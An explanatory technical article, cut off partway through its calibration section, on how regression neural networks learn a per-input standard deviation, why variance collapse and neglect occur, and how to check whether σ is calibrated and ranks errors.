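# Predicted per-sample uncertainty in neural networks: how to tell whether it identifies hard-to-predict inputs

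## What a predicted standard deviation is and what people use it for

A regression network predicts a number from an input, such as a molecule's solubility from its structure or a car's drag from its shape. An ordinary regression network outputs only the prediction, with no indication of how far it may be from the truth. Many networks now also output a standard deviation σ, which represents the typical size of the error on that input. Users often take a large σ to mean that the prediction will be wrong and a small σ to mean that they can rely on it. This interpretation combines several claims, and some can be true of a network while others are false.

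### A prediction and a spread

Adding the second number takes only a small change to the network. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which shared layers turn the input x into a list of features that two output heads use. One head produces the mean μ(x), which is the prediction. The other head, the variance output, produces the variance σ²(x), whose square root is the predicted standard deviation σ(x). A network with this layout is a mean-variance network. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common approach to heteroscedastic data, meaning data whose spread changes from input to input. Data with one spread for all inputs are homoscedastic.

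The two outputs get their joint meaning from a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, treat each observed target y as one draw from a Gaussian whose centre and width come from the network:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\ \sigma^2(x)\big)$$

Training adjusts both outputs so that the observed targets become as probable as possible under this assumption.

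In a Gaussian distribution, about 68% of draws fall within 1σ of the mean, 95% within 1.96σ, and 99.73% within 3σ, according to Taylor and Kuyatt (1994), *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*. So if a network predicts a melting point of 150 °C with σ = 4 °C, the true value should lie between 146 and 154 °C about 68% of the time, and between 142.2 and 157.8 °C about 95% of the time. The share of true values that fall inside such intervals is called the coverage. *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2026), a paper on inferring a planet's properties from one passage across its star, uses coverage at 68% and 95% to test its 1σ and 2σ intervals.

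Over many inputs with the same correct σ, the mean squared error equals σ², whatever the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are also Gaussian, the average absolute error is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertain of uncertainties?*). The percentage of true values within a given number of σ of the prediction also depends on the shape. If most errors are tiny and a few are very large, σ² can equal the mean squared error while far more than 68% of the true values lie within one σ of the prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian may be too restrictive for some data and suggest heavier-tailed distributions for such data.

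### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

A prediction can be wrong for two kinds of reason. Noise uncertainty, which the literature calls aleatoric, comes from randomness in the target that more data of the same kind would not remove. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings differ slightly and taking more of them doesn't make the next one less noisy. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) argues that this is the more useful of the two to model when datasets are very large, because extra data cannot remove it.

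Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the network has not learned. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) defines it as the uncertainty that more data and better models could in theory remove. A classifier trained on 100 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats, and more cat photographs would help. The total predicted variance is the noise variance plus the model variance.

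Training fits σ² to the gap between prediction and target, which includes the network's own errors as well as noise. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß, 2026) questions the common assumption that the variance output captures noise alone. Computer simulations are a good test, because a simulation with a fixed input and fixed settings gives the same result every time and so contains no noise. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained networks to imitate simulations of airflow and car crashes. One of their models had a learned variance output, which supplied nearly all of the model's total σ for airflow around cars. They interpret this output as the scale of the model's remaining errors, since the simulations had no randomness.

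The variance output does not fully capture model uncertainty. The network learns this output from its errors on the training inputs, and those errors do not determine what σ should be for an input far from those inputs.

### What people do with σ

Many users want σ so they can decide which predictions to withhold. An engineering team that has replaced a slow simulation with a fast network can rank designs by σ and simulate only the most uncertain ones. Tangsali and colleagues test this procedure. In drug research, *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) proposes using σ to decide which predictions about new compounds to trust. Someone screening a large library of molecules uses the low-σ end of the ranking instead. Rasmussen and colleagues note that the screener keeps a few promising candidates, so a low σ needs to go with a markedly lower error.

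σ also helps in choosing which data to label. A label may cost a laboratory measurement or hours of computation, and active learning spends that budget on the inputs where the current network is most uncertain. Yin, Panapitiya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction*, studied the approach on the solubility of 17,149 molecules and the redox potential (how readily a molecule gains or loses electrons) of 77,547. The best strategy helped the networks extend to new types of molecule faster than random selection did, but only slightly.

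Scientists and engineers also pass σ on as an error bar to a later calculation. Suppose the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of predictions, q = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …, and the errors are independent. Then

$$\sigma_q^2 = a_1^2\sigma_1^2 + a_2^2\sigma_2^2 + \dots$$

If every σ going into the calculation is half the size it should be, the resulting σ is too. Assuming that errors are independent can make the result just as wrong. Drag is a sum over thousands of points on a car's surface, and errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated, so they don't cancel. Tangsali and colleagues computed the σ of the drag in two ways for an ensemble of five separately trained networks, once with the independent formula and once by computing the drag from each network's complete prediction. The two results differed by a factor of 15 to 22. So even if σ is correct at every point, the error bar on the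 total can be wrong.

### Three claims in one phrase

People sum up the hope behind all these uses by saying that the network knows when it is unsure. The phrase covers three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The sizes are right on average: over a set of inputs, the errors are as large as the σ values imply. This is calibration.
- The ordering is right: inputs with a larger σ tend to have larger errors. This is ranking.
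- Calibration and ranking both survive on new kinds of input, that is, under distribution shift.

The uses differ in which of these they need.

| Use of σ | Calibration | Ranking | Survival on new kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a fixed share of predictions, largest σ first | Not needed | Needed | Needed if new kinds can arrive |
| Withhold whenever σ exceeds a limit in real units | Needed | Needed | Needed if new kinds can arrive |
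| Choose which data to label | Usually not needed | Needed, for model uncertainty | Needed |
| Pass error bars to a later calculation | Needed | Not needed for its own sake | Needed if the calculation includes new kinds |

An engineer who accepts every prediction with σ below 2 millimetres needs σ to be calibrated, because the limit is in real units. Choosing which inputs to label requires ranking them by model uncertainty, because another label helps little when a high σ reflects noise. It also depends heavily on how σ behaves under distribution shift, since the inputs most worth labelling are often those least like the existing data. Calibration matters for labelling too when the strategy weighs σ against the predicted value, as Bayesian optimisation does when searching for the best molecule.

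For σ to be used as an error bar, it isn't enough for its size to be right on average over all inputs. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) warns that σ can be too small where it is low and too large where it is high, with the two errors cancelling in the overall average. A calculation that uses only the low-σ inputs would then have error bars that are too narrow.

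A predicted σ can help rank errors even when it is poorly calibrated and fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. Tangsali and colleagues trained a network on cars with one rear shape, the fastback. They obtained one of their estimates by dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on repeated passes and takes the spread of the answers as σ. On new fastbacks, intervals meant to cover 95% of the true values covered only 51%. Across points on a car, the rank correlation between σ and the error was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The average σ of each car did no better than chance at telling fastbacks from notchbacks, a similar body shape that was not in the training data. An engineer could use this σ to find doubtful regions on a fastback, but not to detect that a car has an unfamiliar shape.

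*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that a model that predicts zero for every input can perfectly satisfy a standard definition of calibration if its variance accounts for the resulting errors. Yin and colleagues scored each molecule by its distance from the nearest training molecules. This score is not in the units of the target, so calibration does not apply to it, but it did better than the other methods they tried on molecules unlike the training data.

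### Why one error cannot settle one σ

Comparing a prediction with the true value is not enough to check σ for a single input, because σ describes a spread and the input supplies only one draw from it. A small error is compatible with a large σ, since the middle of a wide Gaussian is still its most probable region. Taylor and Kuyatt note that a laboratory measurement can likewise be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty. Comparing the errors on two inputs hardly helps, because if the correct σ is 2 for one and 4 for the other, the first will still have the larger error about 30% of the time. An error of ten σ would count heavily against the estimate, although errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian could also produce it.

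Repeated measurements at the same input would show how much the outcome varies there, but most datasets don't have them. In survival prediction, for example, each patient has only one survival time, which is why *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) calls calibration for individuals ideal but impractical.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) proved a general version of this in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. Their result covers any model that outputs one fixed distribution per input, and any test on a finite dataset that the model has some chance of passing. If exact inputs never repeat, there is always another possible source of data on which the model passes the test at least as often, even though its distributions are badly wrong for almost every input. For example, if each input had a single fixed target, and the targets varied from one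 input to the next in a way that resembled noise, the right σ would be zero everywhere. Yet a sample with one target per input would look just like a sample from a noisy source.

Any practical check therefore pools many inputs and tests whether their errors, taken together, fit their σ values. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, the firm link between σ and error holds for averages. Larger pools make these averages more informative.

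### An invented case with known spreads

Real data never reveal the true spread for each input, so an invented case is useful for seeing what a check can detect. Suppose a network makes predictions for a large number of inputs, and its errors are Gaussian and average zero. For 90% of the inputs, the easy ones, the true spread of the error is 1. For the other 10%, the hard ones, it is 3. The units do not matter. Three estimates of σ accompany the same predictions, so the errors are identical in all three:

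- The true σ: 1 for every easy input and 3 for every hard one.
- A constant σ of 1.34 for every input, which is the root-mean-square error over the whole mixture. It makes no distinction between easy and hard inputs.
- The true σ halved: 0.5 for every easy input and 1.5 for every hard one. It keeps the order of the true values at half their size.

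## Training the variance output

Real training data don't include the true spread of the target at each input, so a network has to learn σ from the errors alone. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) described the method that most mean-variance networks still use.

### The loss and its two gradients

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigns to the target. For a Gaussian, this negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

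$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

where y is the target and μ the prediction. The first term penalises a σ that is needlessly large. The second term is the squared error relative to σ², and it penalises errors that are larger than the stated σ. Suppose the error is 2. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.00 for σ = 1, 1.19 for σ = 2 and 1.51 for σ = 4. The minimum is at σ = 2, the size of the error.

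Training adjusts the two outputs according to two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

Gradient descent moves μ towards the target in steps proportional to 1/σ². It raises σ² when the squared error is larger than σ² and lowers it when the squared error is smaller. If σ is the same constant for all inputs, the gradient on μ is proportional to the gradient of ordinary squared-error training. Because a variance has to be positive, Nix and Weigend computed it with an exponential. Many later networks use the softplus function, log(1 + eᵃ), instead.

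The NLL also serves as a score on new data, where lower is better. Its value depends on the units of the target and can be negative, so only differences between methods matter. If one method's NLL is lower by 1, the density it assigns to the true values is about 2.7 times as high on geometric average.

In the invented case, the NLL without its constant term is 0.61 for the true σ, 0.79 for the constant σ and 1.42 for the halved σ. The constant σ scores better than the halved one, although it doesn't rank the inputs at all and the halved one ranks them perfectly. The NLL combines calibration and ranking in a single number, so a wrong scale alone can cause a poor score.

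### What the best σ contains

Consider one input x and hold the prediction μ(x) fixed. Averaged over the targets that can occur at x, the loss is ½ log σ² + E[(y − μ(x))² | x] / (2σ²). Its derivative is zero when

$$\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\big]$$

The derivative is negative below this value and positive above it, so this is the minimum. The best variance is therefore the expected squared error at that input, whether or not the errors are Gaussian.

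If m(x) is the average target at x, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + \big(m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The variance of the targets at x includes noise and the effect of any relevant information missing from the input. The squared gap between μ(x) and m(x) is the network's own error, for example from underfitting. Suppose that solubility measurements of one molecule scatter with a standard deviation of 1 and that the network's prediction is 2 too low. The best σ² is then 1 + 4 = 5. If temperature, which the dataset does not record, also shifts half of the measurements up by 3 and the other half down by 3, this adds 9, giving σ² = 14 and σ ≈ 3.7. It is impossible to tell from σ alone how much of the error comes from each cause.

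Nix and Weigend already described their σ² as the sum of noise and model error, and they demonstrated this with a network trained to predict the intensity of a laser. The only known noise came from rounding the measurements, and it was about the same everywhere. The predicted σ nevertheless ranged from 0.50 to 6.92, so it mostly reflected how poorly the network modelled the laser at each point. Both calibration and ranking were worse on new data. On the training points, 69% of errors were within one σ and 95% within two, but on about 24,000 new points these shares fell to 63% and 88%. The correlation between σ and the absolute error fell from 0.56 to 0.37.

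On new points from artificial data with a known spread, the network's σ had a correlation of 0.55 with the absolute error. Even the true σ reached only 0.58, because each error is a single draw.

### Collapse: σ shrinks towards zero

The best σ² at an input depends on all the targets that could occur there, but training uses only the targets in the dataset, and a large network can fit those exactly, noise included. When the error on a training point is zero, the loss is ½ log σ², which has no lower limit. The gradient on σ² is then 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 at σ = 1 and 50 at σ = 0.1, so σ² falls faster as it gets smaller.

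On new inputs the errors have their usual size, but σ is close to zero. An error of 1 with σ = 0.05 adds 200 to the loss.

Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives a formula for how far the training errors understate the errors on new targets. At the same inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{squared error on a new target}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{squared error on the training target}] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\mu)$$

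The covariance measures how closely the prediction at a training input follows the particular target in the dataset, and it tends to grow as the network overfits. Regier's networks infer the hidden parameters of a simulator from its output, and the Gaussian version of this task is essentially mean-variance regression. In one run with 10,000 training examples, the predictions improved for 337 passes through the data while the calibration of σ got steadily worse.

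Variance collapse, in which σ shrinks to almost nothing, mainly damages calibration. Jordahn and colleagues found that the collapsed σ often still ranked the test inputs correctly by difficulty. In those cases, multiplying every variance by one constant fitted on held-out data restored the scale.

An earlier line of work tried to prevent collapse with regularisation, which adds a penalty on large network weights. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, used separate networks for the mean and the variance and trained them with the loss

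$$\rho\,L + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2\big]$$

Here θ and φ are the weights of the mean and variance networks. The number ρ sets the importance of the data relative to the penalties, and γ sets how much of the penalty falls on the mean network. With almost no penalty, the networks collapsed. With most of the penalty on the mean network, the predictions were nearly flat and σ matched each training error. When regularisation was weak, a small change in its strength could switch the networks between these opposite failures. Useful solutions lay between the extremes.

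Wong-Toi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a mathematical model that contains no neural network, in which the loss has no minimum without regularisation. They also reduced the search for good penalties from two settings to one. Even a search over one setting requires many training runs, which Jordahn and colleagues consider impractical for very large models. They also doubt that penalising the mean is the right approach, because large networks can keep improving on new data after they have fitted every training point.

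### Neglect: poorly fitted points lose their influence

The gradient on μ is divided by σ², so for the same error, a point with σ = 10 counts 1/100 as much as a point with σ = 1. This helps when the large σ reflects noise, since a noisy target contains little information about the mean. In Nix and Weigend's artificial example, joint training with these weights lowered the squared error on new points from 0.593 to 0.570 of the target's variance. The true function would have given 0.563.

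The 1/σ² weighting does harm in regions the network has not yet learned. Large errors there make σ rise, and the larger σ weakens the correction to μ, so the errors stay large. Once σ² matches the squared error, the gradient on μ has size 1/|error|, rather than |error| as in squared-error training, so the points with the largest errors get the smallest corrections. Nix and Weigend warned about this problem in their original paper.

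In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared-error loss, the network fitted the curve as well as possible after 100,000 updates. With the negative log-likelihood (NLL), it still had not fitted the curve after 10 million. Other optimisers, settings and architectures gave the same result.

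Seitzer and colleagues tracked how the failure developed during training. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a σ that matched the distance to the curve. Errors above and below the line balanced, so nothing pushed the network away from this solution. When it eventually fitted one stretch of the curve, σ fell there, and that stretch began to dominate the gradient. The effect on μ was the same as drawing training points from the other stretches less often, with the chance of drawing a point from a badly fitted stretch falling from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

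The same pattern appeared in data on how an object moves when a simulated agent acts on it. NLL training gave a root-mean-square error of 0.0192, and squared-error training gave 0.0068. The points with large errors and large σ were those with non-trivial physical interactions, and these points mattered most for the task.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced the sine failure and found that longer training did not solve it. They also give a simple example of how a network can get stuck. Suppose 100 targets lie around 2 with a spread of 0.5, 100 lie around 5 with a spread of 0.1, and a model fits one mean to all of them and a separate σ to each group. The loss has a minimum near 2 and a lower one near 5, but a model whose mean starts near 2 can stay there.

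It is hard to tell from σ that training has neglected some inputs. These inputs have large errors and a large σ, so both calibration and ranking can look good. The σ correctly identifies inputs that this network predicts badly, but a network trained with squared error might have predicted many of them well.

### Changing how the mean learns

The oldest remedy for neglect is a warm-up, and Nix and Weigend recommended training the mean alone, with σ held constant, before training the two together. Sluijterman and colleagues found that a warm-up was enough to fit the sine curve. A stronger penalty on the variance part of the network also worked without a warm-up.

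Seitzer and colleagues proposed a different loss, the β-NLL, which multiplies each point's NLL by a power of its own variance:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean that training treats the enclosed quantity as a constant and computes no gradient through it. The gradients become

$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}$$

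Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and β = 1 gives the squared-error gradient on the mean. At β = 0.5, the gradient on the mean is the error divided by σ, so a point with σ = 10 gets 1/10 the weight of a point with σ = 1. For any β, the gradient on σ² is still zero when σ² equals the squared error.

The paper recommends β = 0.5 as a starting point. Across 12 standard regression datasets, prediction error was statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on five datasets with the ordinary NLL, seven with β = 0.5 and all twelve with squared-error training. Learning σ therefore still reduced accuracy on some datasets.

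Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, set out to remove this cost entirely. They call a mean-variance network faithful if its predictions are at least as accurate as those of the same network without the variance output. Their method makes two changes to the gradients. It multiplies the gradient on μ by σ², which cancels the weighting and leaves μ − y. It also stops the variance gradient before the layers that the two outputs share. An equivalent loss is

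$$L_{\text{faithful}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\lfloor\mu\rfloor)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is computed from shared features that training also treats as constants. The authors prove that, with the same random seed, the mean receives exactly the same updates as in a network without a variance output. The β-NLL with β = 1 does not guarantee this, because its variance gradient still changes the shared layers.

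The drawback is that the shared layers learn only what helps to predict the mean. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with data whose mean depends on one input variable and whose spread depends on another. Training only on the mean does not encourage the network to retain the second variable, and the variance output cannot recover it if the shared layers have discarded it.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, try to keep training from neglecting rare targets, such as very old ages when predicting age from photographs. They weight the squared error on the mean by 1 + w·σ, where w is larger for rarer targets, so a larger σ gives a point more influence on the mean. This could be a poor choice if the rare targets are also very noisy.

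| Training method | Weight of an error on the mean | Weight at σ = 10 relative to σ = 1 | Variance gradient reaches shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL | 1/σ² | 1/100 | Yes |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1/σ | 1/10 | Yes |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | No |

Another proposal, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), is to have the network predict η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²), from which μ and σ² can be computed. This is intended to make training more stable.

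None of these changes prevents collapse, because σ still learns from errors on points that the mean has already fitted. With the β-NLL, the gradient on σ² at zero error is 1/(2σ^(2−2β)). For β = 0.5 this is 1/(2σ), which still pushes σ down, though more slowly than the ordinary NLL does. Jordahn and colleagues compared the methods on predicting the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital. Before they rescaled the variances, the test NLL was 281 for ordinary NLL training, 164 for the faithful method and 62 for the β-NLL. After they multiplied each network's variances by one fitted constant, it was −1.94, −1.72 and −1.92, respectively.

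### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Collapse occurs because the mean and the variance learn from the same targets. Nix and Weigend had already proposed training them on separate data at first. They trained the mean on one half of the data, then froze it and trained the variance output on its errors on the other half. Finally, they trained the whole network together.

Stirn and colleagues object to training the mean first and the variance afterward. Someone has to decide when the mean has finished learning, and stopping too early can give poor results. If the mean and the variance have separate networks, both networks also have to learn many of the same features.

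Regier's method, cross-fitting, uses all the training data to fit both the mean and the spread. It divides the training set into, say, ten parts and trains ten mean networks, each without one of the parts. Every training point then has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. The spread, σ, is then fitted to the errors of these predictions. The average of squared error divided by σ² should be 1. In Regier's synthetic tests, it was as high as 1.51 with standard training. With cross-fitting, it was within a few percent of 1 in every case but one, where it was 1.15. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train ten mean networks.

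Jordahn and colleagues start from one network that has already been trained on the mean alone, and they leave it unchanged. They record the features z_l at each layer l and fit a small linear variance output to each layer on held-out data:

$$\sigma_l^2(x) = \mathrm{softplus}\big(w_l^\top z_l(x)\big)$$

The final prediction is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians with the same mean μ(x) and different variances σ_l²(x). Its variance is the average of the σ_l²(x). Using several layers addresses Stirn and colleagues' concern about relearning features. It also makes the variance estimate less dependent on the last layer, which may have discarded information about the spread.

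The last layer alone was a poor basis for a linear variance output. On 10 of 13 prediction tasks, a small nonlinear network on that layer could match the best linear output from an earlier layer, so the last layer usually still contained the information, but in a form that a linear output could not use. The nonlinear network needed careful tuning and sometimes failed badly without it.

### How the methods compared

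On 13 tasks, Jordahn and colleagues compared their method with a network that has one σ for all inputs, ordinary NLL training, the η₁ and η₂ version, the β-NLL and the faithful method. Ten of the tasks were to predict properties of molecules in the QM9 dataset, with 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. The other three were to estimate age from face photographs in UTKFace, house values in the California Housing dataset and the release year of songs.

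They tried to make the comparison fair by fitting one scale factor on the held-out data for each method that learned σ during training, and for the single σ. They also used those data to choose β for the β-NLL and to decide when to stop training, based on the accuracy of the mean. The results are averages over three random seeds, or five for the housing and song data.

The table shows the test NLL for six of the 13 tasks.

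| Task | One σ for all | Ordinary NLL | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest occupied orbital energy | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.72 | **−1.96** |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | **−3.46** |
| Polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | **−1.40** | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | **3.25** |
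| California house values | 0.663 | 0.546 | **0.434** | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Release year of a song | 3.60 | 3.38 | **3.35** | 3.38 | 3.36 |

Fitting the variance on held-out data gave the best NLL on ten of the 13 tasks. On five of those ten, the margin over the next best method was 0.05 or less. On four others, the margin was 0.26 to 0.52, but these tasks all predict energies of the same molecules. Because the energies are closely related, they are weaker evidence than four independent tasks would be.

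On these four energy targets, the networks that learned σ during training predicted almost the same σ for every molecule. On the internal energy at absolute zero, ordinary NLL training barely beat using a single σ for all molecules. Rescaling σ could not help, because σ also largely failed to rank molecules by how hard they were to predict. Only the variance fitted on held-out data varied usefully between molecules, but it was worse than the end-to-end estimates at recognising unfamiliar molecules.

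The method performed worse on California house values, where the faithful method was also better. The ordinary networks had not collapsed on this dataset. Their NLL before rescaling was 0.679, close to the rescaled value of 0.546. Jordahn and colleagues think training stopped there before the networks could fit every point. In that case, there would be less to correct by fitting the variance on held-out data.

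The method was weak on polarisability at least partly because it uses the one-σ network's predictions, which fitting a variance afterwards cannot correct. That network's average absolute error on this task was 0.077, compared with 0.043 for the β-NLL.

The method did less well on its prediction intervals than on the NLL. Averaged over all tasks, its 95% intervals covered 96.8% of the true values and its 80% intervals covered 88.6%, so they were generally too wide. Jordahn and colleagues also ranked the methods with a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. The β-NLL ranked ahead of the mixture of layers on average, and a single linear output that used all the layers together ranked first, although its intervals were slightly too narrow.

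They also tested how many held-out points the method needs. On the internal energy at room temperature, fitting the variance with as few as 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, gave a better NLL than training σ end to end. The mixture made this possible, since the outputs for single layers were much more sensitive to the amount of data. However, this is one of the four energies on which the other networks had lost their ranking, so they were weak baselines. The 200 molecules also appear to have been used only to fit the variance, after the full held-out set had been used to decide when to stop training the mean.

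Jordahn and colleagues also applied the method to UMA and AllScAIP, two large networks that predict the energies of molecules and were trained on 100 million of them. Retraining these networks with a variance output would have taken too much computation. Once the networks had processed the data, fitting the variance took about an hour on one processor core. For each network, the team used three separate samples of 10,000 held-out molecules and 10,000 test molecules.

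For UMA, the NLL fell from 0.290 with one σ for all inputs to −1.36 with a σ predicted for each input, so the density at the true values was about five times as high, as a geometric average. For AllScAIP, it fell from −0.354 to −1.94. Removing the predictions with the largest σ first reduced the average error almost as fast as removing those with the largest errors first, which shows that σ contained a great deal of information about the errors. The results do not show that the method is better than end-to-end training at this scale, because the main baseline was a single σ. For UMA, a single linear output on all the layers was less reliable than the mixture, with an average NLL of 2.07 and large differences between runs.

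### Does neglect still matter?

Jordahn and colleagues did not see the optimisation trouble that Seitzer and colleagues had described. In their experiments, networks trained with the ordinary NLL predicted about as accurately as those trained with squared error. They suggest that earlier researchers may have stopped training too soon because they used the NLL on held-out validation data to decide when to stop. Collapse makes this NLL worse while the predictions are still improving, so stopping at its minimum leaves a poorly fitted mean, which can look like an optimisation problem.

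Regier's results support this explanation. In the run described above, pass 278 was selected for its validation NLL, but the predictions kept improving until pass 337. A similar network trained only on squared error reached a lower error than the NLL network ever did. So stopping too early was part of the problem, but training longer with the NLL would not have closed the whole gap.

Early stopping cannot explain the failure on the sine curve, which the network had still not fitted after 10 million updates. The problem also appears to a small degree in Jordahn and colleagues' own results. On the four molecular energies, ordinary NLL training gave average absolute errors 4 to 7% larger than squared-error training, though it was slightly more accurate on some other tasks.

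Small datasets can also make training unstable. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on 10 to 2,000 examples from six datasets and repeated each experiment 50 times. It scored the whole predicted distribution, so the score reflects both μ and σ. On several real datasets, networks with a variance output gave very different scores from one run to the next, and the differences sometimes grew with more training data. In the worst case, on data about bicycle rentals in Seoul, only 5.9% of single runs came within 10% of the average score. Replacing the NLL with the β-NLL greatly reduced the instability. This suggests that the loss contributes to it, although the paper does not claim to have established the full mechanism.

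The disagreement probably reflects different conditions. Jordahn and colleagues used modern networks with at least 13,000 training examples. Seitzer and colleagues' clearest failure came from fitting a small network to a rapidly varying function with almost no noise, and Zhan and colleagues' came from training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Collapse is the more likely problem in a large network trained long enough to fit its data, and neglect is a greater risk in the other settings.

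A direct test of whether a mean-variance network has neglected some inputs is to train the same architecture with squared error alone, stop training both networks according to the accuracy of their predictions, and compare their errors on held-out data. If the mean-variance network is clearly worse, some of its large σ values probably mark inputs that it could have learned to predict better.

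## Checking that the predicted sizes match the errors

To check calibration, one needs a set of inputs with known true values, together with the network's prediction μ and its σ for each of them. These data should have played no part in building the estimate. If they helped someone decide when to stop training, or to fit the scale of σ, the estimate has already adapted to them and will look better than it is. The check goes from coarse to fine:

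1. Compute the z-score of each input, z = (y − μ)/σ, which is the error in units of the stated σ.
2. Check that the mean of z² is close to 1 and the mean of z is close to 0.
3. Check that intervals at several levels, such as 50%, 68%, 90% and 95%, contain those shares of the true values.
4. Sort the inputs by σ, divide them into bins, and compare the errors with σ in each bin.
5. Repeat the comparison with bins based on properties of the inputs.

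An estimate can pass the early steps and fail a later one. The table shows this for the invented case, in which 90% of inputs are easy (true spread 1) and 10% are hard (true spread 3). The figures assume a test set large enough that sampling noise is negligible. The table adds a fourth estimate to the earlier three, the shuffled σ, which has the right set of values but assigns them to inputs at random. The last column is the binned error from step 4, where 0 is perfect.

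| Estimate | Mean z² | Coverage at 50% | At 68% | At 90% | At 95% | Binned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True σ | 1.00 | 50% | 68% | 90% | 95% | 0% |
| Constant σ of 1.34 | 1.00 | 59% | 77% | 93% | 95% | 0% |
| True σ halved | 4.00 | 26% | 38% | 59% | 67% | 100% |
| True σ shuffled | 1.64 | 51% | 67% | 87% | 91% | 36% |

### The mean of z²

If σ is correct at an input, z² averages 1 there, whatever the shape of the error distribution. A mean of 4 over the test set, as with the halved σ, indicates that σ is too small by a factor of about √4 = 2.

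The constant σ also has a mean z² of 1. The mean is 0.56 on the easy inputs, where σ is larger than the typical error, and 5 on the hard inputs, so the overall mean is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 1. A mean far from 1 is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a mean of 1 does not show that σ is right for any particular group of inputs.

The mean of z detects a systematic error in the predictions. Suppose every prediction is 0.5 too low, the errors otherwise scatter with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 1.12. The mean of z² is 1 because σ includes the bias, but the mean of z is 0.45. Raising every prediction by 0.5 would allow a σ of 1.

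Some studies instead compare the mean of σ² with the mean squared error. This comparison ignores which σ belongs to which error, so the shuffled σ passes it, with both averages equal to 1.8, even though its mean z² is 1.64 instead of 1. Pernot, a chemist who has examined these tests in a series of papers, prefers the mean of z² for this reason.

### Coverage and quantile calibration

For a Gaussian, the 50%, 68%, 90% and 95% intervals extend 0.67σ, 1σ, 1.645σ and 1.96σ on either side of the prediction. Coverage at each level is the share of inputs whose absolute error is below that multiple of σ. Too little coverage usually means that σ is too small. If σ is half its correct value, only 38% of true values lie within one σ of the prediction, instead of 68%.

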